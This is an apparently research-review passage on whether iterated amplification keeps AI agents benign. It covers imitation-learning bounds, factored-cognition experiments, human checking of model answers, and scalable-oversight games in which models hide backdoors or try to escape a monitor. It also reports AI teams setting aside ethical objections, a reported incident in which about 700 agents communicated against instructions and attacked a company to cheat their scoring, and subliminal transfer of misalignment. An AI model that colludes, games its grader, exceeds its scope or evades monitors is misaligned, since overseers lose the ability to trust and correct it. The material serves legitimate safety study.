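Cohen and colleagues tried this on an invented travel agency whose clients want restaurant recommendations and leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the travel agent who makes the recommendations. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which would involve a request. Across twenty runs, the imitator asked her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The theoretical limit on how often it asks is far higher, at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight.

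Under the theorem that matters most for safety, the imitator is unlikely to cause an event that the human would almost never cause. The theorem assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If the human would never cause the event, the imitator's chance of causing it is no higher than the small chance that the correct model drops out. If the human's chance is tiny but above zero, the bound improves so slowly as that chance shrinks that it has almost no practical value. With the numbers from the travel agency, the bound falls below 100% only if the human's probability has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The imitator did well in that example, so the weak bound does not mean that it is dangerous, but the proof can't explain why it did well.

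The correct model also has to be in the collection from the start. Cohen and colleagues admit this is unrealistic in many settings, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person. They hope a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

In his 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen claimed that the method limits what mesa-optimisers could achieve, but not that they would be easy to eliminate in practice. A mesa-optimiser is a learned program that pursues a goal of its own. The inner alignment problem is to make sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for.

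Much of the discussion under the post was about how many times the imitator must query the human. A competent treacherous model makes almost no mistakes before it turns, so ordinary observations won't expose it. If there are many such models and each turns at a different time, the imitator has to query the human repeatedly. The number of models it must outlast depends on their weights relative to the correct model's. If the weights depend on program length, each extra bit in the correct model halves its weight. With α set at a fixed fraction of w, this raises the upper bound on queries about sixteenfold.

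One commenter expected the shortest treacherous model and the shortest intended one to differ in length by at least about one part in a billion. If describing a person took a trillion bits, a difference that small would be a thousand bits, and the shorter model would start with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the other. This would be harmless if the intended model were the shorter one, but nobody knows whether it is. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the imitator could begin by watching the human for a while. This would quickly raise the correct model's weight if most of the others made early mistakes, but it would not eliminate treacherous models that predicted correctly until later.

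Other readers objected to the scope of the result. One thought that it did not solve the inner alignment problem. Another compared the method to making a lion safe by removing its ability to imagine eating the shepherd, and preferred changing the lion's surroundings or rewards. In a later paper, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reject six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a hidden subroutine taking over the imitator.

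The imitation theorem comes closest of these results to supporting the premise that a benign overseer produces a benign agent, because it covers new situations as well as ones the imitator has already seen. But the imitator must be able to consult its overseer whenever it is unsure. If the overseer is an amplified system that takes a day to answer each question, 487 questions would take sixteen months.

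### From one round to many

Nobody appears to have proved a theorem that covers a whole sequence of rounds with learned, imperfect agents. Applying the imitation theorem repeatedly works poorly. With the travel agency's numbers, the bound is useful in the second round only if the first agent's chance of causing a disaster has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. To guarantee that, the human's own chance would have to be far smaller still. The debate theorems don't cover this case either, because they assume debaters who already play well and they guarantee correct answers, which a malign agent could also give.

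Several results from 2026 bear more closely on parts of the problem. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) allows for imperfect steps. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds with at least 99% probability if each step has at most a one in 100,000 chance of error, even if the errors are not independent. Repeated comparison can reduce one source of error to that level. If a selector picks the better of two options 60% of the time, a majority vote over about 580 independent comparisons is enough. But the theorem is about correct reasoning within a single amplified process, and it requires a selector that is better than chance at every step.

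*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) deals with checks on a proposed successor. If the checks are independent and meet the paper's conditions, N of them reduce the error to at most e^(−N/18), or about 0.4% for 100 checks. The paper warns that a learned judge needs a separate justification, which repeated agreement does not provide. This warning applies to an overseer trained in earlier rounds, since it is a learned judge.

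*GUARD* (2026) does cover many rounds. Its method accepts a change to a system only if the measured average score on a fixed set of tasks rises, and the paper proves that this recorded score never falls. An agent that behaves well on those tasks and badly elsewhere would pass every time.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) gives an impossibility result for a checker that approves or rejects an endless series of changes, when safe and unsafe changes partly resemble each other. To keep the total risk finite, the checker has to become stricter over time. Under the paper's conditions, it then rejects so many safe changes that the expected number it approves is finite. Amplification does not need an endless series. Developers who planned twenty rounds could keep the total risk below 1% by allowing 0.05% per round, but they would need a way to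 measure how often a malign agent passes the check.

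## Experiments with groups of people

Researchers can test part of Christiano's scheme without training an AI, by having people act as the amplified system. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano observes that if no set of rules would let workers who each have only a short time complete a task together, repeated amplification can't produce an AI that completes it either, since even HCH is only a very large group of such workers. He therefore suggests starting with people who each think for, say, an hour, and looking for ways to organise them so that the group can do more than any member.

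He thought the most interesting obstacle was a concept slightly too complicated for any one worker, which is a milder version of the problem facing one-day workers who have never encountered calculus. He also suggested a variant in which people quickly evaluate an expert's argument instead of solving the problem themselves. He doubted this would be much easier, because a group that can judge arguments well can also use that ability to build them.

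Such experiments mostly measure competence. The participants want to do well and the tasks are harmless, so a wrong answer is a mistake. A failure is only weak evidence that a task is impossible, since a few dozen people working for an hour do a tiny fraction of the labour that amplification assumes. A success would show that people can divide up the task, but not that an agent trained to copy them would stay benign.

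### Ten minutes per programmer

Many of the early tests came from Ought, a research non-profit whose donors included Christiano. It studied "factored cognition", solving hard problems in pieces small enough for people who know little about the whole. In a series of experiments called Relay, which Ought (2018) described in a progress update, programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. One problem is to find the smallest cube number for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, left notes and any code for the next person, and then dropped out.

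Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in total, and solved four of the puzzles. Each puzzle received an average of seven attempts, or about 70 minutes of work, including the time each newcomer spent reading the notes.

Ought attributed this result only partly to the division of labour. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time, and strangers sometimes introduced bugs that their successors did not find. Most people also needed several turns to learn that they helped the group more by leaving clear notes than by rushing ahead. Some puzzles divided naturally. In a discussion titled *solving math problems by relay*, one participant recalled a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of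 the problem.

A second series of experiments was closer to Christiano's trees of questions. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations worked mainly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person saw a small piece of a problem, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass subquestions to others. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few questions.

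Ought called these experiments exploratory and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It was confident that participants could learn to answer the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected that the experiments had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. The time limit made people frantic, so the researchers came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write.

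### Judging an argument one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to evaluate answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, for example, and if experts can already produce good answers, there is no point in reconstructing their work. Evaluation also helps train an agent that can't copy a demonstration exactly, because scoring its imperfect attempts shows which are better.

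In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read no more than 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, while the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a false one. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts replied to each question, and a new judge with the same limits decided which reply to believe.

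If every judge asks all six questions, a tree with three levels below the first judge has 259 judges. In one tree, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without producing a final answer. The researchers then let the experts agree on a single branch to explore. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

The adversary in these experiments was a participant playing a role, and his lies were limited by human skill and by the ban on false quotations. The judges were all honest. An amplified system could face a much more capable deceiver, and some of its judges might be malign too.

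Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using 51 film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

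The analysis covers 49 of these arguments and 2,722 individual judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, did no better than chance. When they judged arguments with subclaims, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones under the most favourable scoring rule, an overall accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the data. Under another reasonable rule, the group accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

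The results depended so much on the scoring rule because judges often disagreed about the same step. When every step must pass, this disagreement matters more as arguments get longer. For example, if a group wrongly rejects one sound step in ten, and its errors are independent, it will accept about 66% of sound four-step arguments but only 4% of sound thirty-step arguments.

Judges were also poor at noticing missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. In one argument, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the critic calling them "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, as a reader of the whole review could tell from details such as one character's college degree. The opposing expert could not fit those scattered details into a 200-character quotation, so the judges drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion from the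 fragment they had.

Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle, even with a few steps. Ought did not establish that breaking arguments into subclaims worked better than showing judges the main claim with a few quotations. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They chose claims suited to the format, so results on other claims could be worse.

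Some of the disagreement may come from the questions themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most such schemes assume one person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. In AI safety research, one piece might be how relevant an experiment is to whether a new model is scheming, and experts may disagree about that too. The paper says that splitting up the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but that how often this is true is an open question.

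### People who check an AI's answers

Once language models could hold useful conversations, researchers could test an overseer who consults a real AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions more accurately than either the model alone or people without its help. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

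Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation. On a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, but harder questions could also have led to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a second task about stories too long to read in the time allowed, where few people could have known the answer already.

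The simple strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and a model gets 60% right, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers the questions she knows and defers to the model on the rest, she scores 76%, which is 16 percentage points above the model. If the model improves to 99%, she scores 99.4%, and her advantage shrinks to 0.4 points. In both cases she catches the model's errors only on questions she could have answered without it.

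Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The model alone was right 75% of the time. With its help, people who had not seen the arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model alone, and those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

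The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on the questions that the model got wrong. Each participant received one of these, and 72 of the 192 chose the right answer, fewer than the 96 expected by chance. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer, or both. People can therefore catch some errors by questioning a model, but here they did so about one time in five. Reading arguments for both sides made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

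In the main experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That group got 73% right and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were 75% accurate, so about 1,700 hours of research produced no improvement over accepting them.

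Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Experts thought only 39% of the suggested research questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. Part of the rise could be reasonable. If an answer is 75% likely to be right, and research exposes a fifth of wrong answers without ever casting doubt on a right one, then someone who finds no problem should be about 79% confident. Participants still became more convinced of false answers, whether through bias or through reasonable inference from a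 weak search.

This is a competence failure, but it matters for benignness because when H accepts an answer she can't check, A is in effect rating itself. A malign A could then get a well-meaning H to approve a harmful answer. Participants in these experiments missed most of GPT-4's mistakes, even though the mistakes weren't attempts to deceive them.

The experiments used laypeople, questions with two possible answers, and models from 2023. Recchia and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the simple methods they tried, and that experts or stronger methods might do better.

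### A second AI to argue the other side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that a full debate can help. They recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each making three short arguments for its assigned statement. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Accuracy among people who questioned a single AI adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

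The benefit was modest, since guessing would have given 50%. Combining judges worked better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate answers, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked over a debate.

Ought's judges were different people, who could notice different flaws in an argument. H's helpers are copies that tend to make the same mistakes, so voting would probably help an amplified system less, although its verdicts might be more consistent than the judges' were.

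The single adviser is also a weak baseline. Carro and colleagues assigned the adviser to the false statement half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues let their model choose its own answer, which makes it much harder for a judge to do better than by simply deferring to it. They knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did with a leading model's own choice of answer.

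Carro and colleagues didn't run that comparison with people, but they put the same kinds of statements to five commercial models, which were right between 85% and 93% of the time without any debate. A person who wanted only the right answer would have done better to copy one of these models than to judge a debate alone. But copying would defeat the purpose of oversight. If a model answers 999 questions in a thousand honestly and misleads the overseer on the last one, deferring to it will give her an excellent average score, but she will approve the misleading answer too.

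## Experiments with models that consult copies of themselves

In Christiano's scheme, H's helpers are copies of the agent she is training, so a direct test of amplification has to let a model consult itself. In an early test, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) replaced H with a short program that could split puzzles into simpler ones. They trained a model to give the answers the program reached with the model's help.

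### A program that only splits puzzles

One of the five puzzles is like working out where a card ends up after several identical shuffles. Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, and we want to know where the card in position 10 will be after 13 shuffles. The program, H, queries the model, A, for the card's position after six shuffles, then for where a card starting in that new position will be after six more. Finally, H looks up the effect of a single shuffle, which it can always do correctly. Another puzzle is to find the shortest route between two points in a network, and a third is to find the value of a variable at the end of a long chain of definitions.

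Four processes run at once. H answers questions with A's help while the system records each subquestion and answer. A second model learns from these records to imitate H, so H is needed less often. This second model answers many more questions, also with A's help, and A trains on the results. A's answers are random at first, so H can only solve puzzles that need no help, such as those with two or three shuffles. Once A has learned those, H can use it to solve slightly harder ones, and this continues up to puzzles with 63 shuffles.

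Christiano and colleagues compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on questions paired with correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles. It took at most modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H per puzzle. If this held for real tasks, people could teach a model with far fewer examples by showing it how to break problems down instead of giving it the answers.

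A was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on each level of puzzle than A was on the level below, because it needed A to answer several questions correctly. These losses were small enough for learning to continue. H also consulted a running average of A's recent versions instead of the latest one, and early tests suggested that this made training more stable. This somewhat supports Christiano's idea of having H consult an older version of A.

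The experiment tested capability. Every puzzle had one right answer, H was a program that split puzzles correctly, and Christiano and colleagues counted how often A was right. An agent that solved these puzzles equally well but behaved badly elsewhere would have had the same score. The researchers also expected that a trained agent would generally not solve problems the way H had divided them. Distillation discards H's small steps, which a person could have inspected.

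### Errors that travel up through a book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues brought people back into the process in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. At each level, people compared the model's summary with the text it had been given, which was made up of earlier summaries at every level but the lowest. Training therefore didn't require people to read whole books, which would have cost over fifty times as much per example.

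But a person checking a higher level cannot tell whether the summaries below it are accurate. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, which the rest of the chapter shows is an invitation to dance. The model had only the passage, and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Someone who saw only this summary would have had no reason to object if the summary above it mentioned a proposal.

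To test the finished summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of forty popular books from 2020. These readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and just over 15% a score of 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones. The whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next.

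More training at the higher levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book, and on the first summary that combined them, did about as well as one trained on every level. The last version of the model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the previous version. One possible reason is that each round of training changes the summaries that the higher levels receive, so the model keeps receiving inputs unlike those it trained on.

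These errors were accidental, but if a malign copy planted a false claim in a low-level summary, the claim could reach the top-level summary in the same way. Keeping the whole tree of summaries gives some protection, because a reader who doubts an isolated claim can trace it back to the original passage. Wu and colleagues had that option because they never distilled the tree into a single model that summarizes a whole book directly.

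### A chain of overseers

Neither experiment included a model trying to deceive its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that case by having language models play games against one another. In these games, the Guard tries to keep control or detect deception, and the Houdini tries to get past it.

The researchers scored the players with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. If a Houdini's score is d points above a Guard's, then

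P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Two sides with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a side that leads by 400 points has about a 91% chance. Each model has separate scores as a Guard and as a Houdini in every game. It also has a score for general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level, a model is too weak to play properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises steadily until the model has mastered the game, and then it levels off. They saw roughly this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. They then turned to four games that resemble oversight:

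| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Helps both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, with little effect for debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot hidden behaviour in a program | Helps both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
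| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Helps the monitor, with little effect for the AI | 9.4% |

The last column is for a chain that starts with a trusted model and ends with a model 400 points higher in general ability. The first Guard oversees a somewhat stronger Houdini. If the Guard wins, a model as strong as that Houdini becomes the next Guard and oversees a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every Guard wins, so its chance of success is the product of the Guards' chances of winning at each step.

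Dividing the same gap into more steps makes each contest easier but adds contests that could go wrong. In an invented example, a Guard has an 800-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both gain one point of skill for each point of general ability. The developers want to oversee a system 1,000 points above their first Guard.

| Number of steps | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
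|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 85% | 72% |
| 6 | 97.5% | 86% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 77% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 35% |

With one large step, the Guard would be 200 points behind and would probably lose. Six steps give the best result. Adding more steps makes each contest only slightly easier for the Guard, because even a Houdini no stronger than the Guard would win about 1% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that in games that strongly favour the Guard, the best number of steps approaches the gap in general ability divided by about 174, which also gives about six here.

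Small steps do not help in every game. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, each extra step adds a contest that the Guard will probably lose, and a single step appeared best in their calculations. Christiano wanted each agent to be only slightly stronger than the last. In this model, such small gaps protect the chain only if overseeing is easier than deceiving for systems of similar ability.

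The percentages for the four games already assume the best number of steps, and they fall when the final system is stronger. Debate has the highest, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. Engels and colleagues ran only single contests. They fitted lines to the scores and calculated how a whole chain would do if its steps were independent and the lines continued.

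### What a win leaves out

These calculations replace a losing Houdini with a trusted Guard of the same strength, although nobody has trained the Houdini to be trustworthy. If an inspector finds a backdoor, for example, the programmer has been shown to be dishonest and should not become the next inspector. Christiano's induction requires the overseer to produce a benign agent, but the games measure only whether the overseer can win against a malign one. A system in use would also have far more than one opportunity to deceive the overseer.

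In another respect, the estimates are too pessimistic, because the researchers told every Houdini to work against its Guard. If only one new system in ten is hostile and a Guard beats hostile systems 60% of the time, the chance of failure at each step is 4% instead of 40%. Nobody knows what share of newly trained systems would be hostile, so a chain's chance of success could be much higher than the table's estimates.

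The overseers also worked without the consultations that are meant to make Christiano's overseer stronger than the agent she trains. Engels and colleagues instead assume that each Guard is weaker than the system it oversees. Their percentages are therefore most relevant to amplification if the consultations strengthen the overseer too little, or if the new agent is better at deceiving than its overseer is at detecting deception.

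The games are also imperfect measures of deception. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to write a working backdoor, but they were no better than weaker models at hiding one that worked. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits and hope that more realistic tests could eventually help estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control.

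### Teams of well-behaved models

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models that behave well alone also behave well as a group. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave the same tasks to one AI model working alone and to a team of copies of that model. Ten tasks were to write business proposals in situations where US regulators had accused real companies of breaking the law. The other two involved writing software. The team members had different roles but a common goal, and in the main comparison nobody told them to behave badly.

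The model was Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic. On a seven-point scale based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team. The single agent refused to write a proposal more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, which explains some of the difference. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. A language model gave these scores, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing whether the single agent or a team had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38.

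The team members' records suggest two reasons. Agents with a broad role often raised ethical concerns, but those with a narrow job, such as financial projections, usually did their part without considering them. When an agent did object or refuse, others ignored it and stopped including it in their emails. The final proposal then drew mainly on the agents willing to take part. This resembles, on a small scale, the selection among ideas that Christiano feared in a large group, except that these agents were selecting collaborators rather than ideas.

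The effect varies between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap on the business proposals shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. On one software task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap stayed at 0.14. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. One scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble following the instructions for working in a team.

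In a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. They asked five Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the cost limit, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

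Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight programmers. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about thirty times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's programs. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's strength or from the team's behaviour on another task.

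Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams on average, and about 4 points of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for whether an agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This result does not prove the cause, because the agents' behaviour was labelled by another language model that knew how each run had ended. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the news task.

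Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling programmers to report their concerns to the manager did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and to give one programmer the authority to change any part of the program to meet them. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that, in groups where one model assigns work to others, defences applied only to the model in charge or only to its subordinates did not solve the problem, and some made it worse.

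These results weaken the claim that a combination of benign agents stays benign, but they do not refute it. Saving money was one of the agents' assigned goals, and there is no sign that any team set out to harm patients. The teams weighted the user's goals differently than the same model did alone, which is closer to neglect than to a new malign aim. The teams also had a simple structure, and nobody trained a new agent on their work.

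They do support Dai's concern about people who see only fragments of a question. H normally sees the whole question, but so did the manager, and that was not enough. In an amplified system, H or one of her helpers might also have to examine the complete answer and be able to change it. That is difficult if H consults thousands of copies because the answer is too large for one person to understand. It would also expose that person to any harmful input that dividing the work was meant to keep from her.

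### An attack by a group of agents

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents did harm outside an experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

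According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of 533 agents that were in contact before the attack, more than 90% took part.

The incident is another sign that similar agents can fail together, which would undermine a vote among them. The group also did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, so cooperation can make harmful behaviour more effective as well as more common.

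It is much weaker evidence about whether benign agents become malign when they work together. Many of these agents were already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. They were not all copies of one model, and METR did not investigate how training had produced their behaviour. The group also had no H to choose the questions, compare the answers or decide what to do with them. In Christiano's scheme, the copies would work for H, but she would still need to know that they were communicating only through her.

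## What a trained successor takes over from its overseer

Each round of distillation trains an agent on text that its overseer wrote, so the overseer can influence the agent without sending it messages. Christiano argues by induction that a benign overseer produces a benign agent as long as the training works. The agent could still pick up an unnoticed flaw in the overseer's answers, or fail to pick up the overseer's good behaviour.

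### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Suppose researchers tell a language model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The training data never mentions owls, but the new model often picks owls when the researchers ask for its favourite animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

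Their best-known experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed through computer code. The result that matters most for amplification is that a misaligned teacher's student produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from its training data.

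Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría also found the effect in smaller models that anyone can download, in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and the student trained on 10,000 of them after filtering. A control student trained on lists that the same model wrote when it had no favourite, to separate the effect of the preference from the effect of training on number lists.

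When the teachers admired politicians instead of animals, the effect could be very large. With Alibaba's Qwen model, the student of a Trump-admiring teacher named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. A simple classifier could barely tell a teacher's lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. But the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a third model, Ministral. It was also weaker when the teachers wrote chess moves, and it sometimes reversed. Qwen, for example, became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers from a teacher that loved elephants.

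The likely reason is that a preference slightly shifts everything the teacher writes, and a student built on the same model can match that shift most easily by adopting the preference. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises a mathematical result by Cloud and colleagues showing that, if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's output either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect in that direction.

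The transfer usually fails when the student and teacher start from different models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student built on the same model as its teacher, which was good at counting letters, became 17 percentage points better at that task by training on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% by practising the task directly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports weak transfer between different models and describes the evidence for it as decent, but some of that transfer may come from hints in the text that the filters missed.

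Researchers also disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also finds less transfer with larger add-ons, and suggests that small ones help because they keep the student close to its starting point. Developers who train every weight may therefore face less risk. However, Nief and colleagues worked with small models, and OpenAI does not publish the training procedure behind the GPT-4.1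 results.

### Why reading the answers is not enough

Subliminal learning shows that a flaw can reach the next agent even when the overseer reads every training answer, judges each one correctly and removes the bad ones. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher with a favourite animal paraphrased ordinary sentences, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Training on them raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. When the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference, the student's preference still rose by 18.1 points.

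The paper suggests tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. This would work for a love of dolphins, because anyone can ask about it, but less well for a malign agent that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

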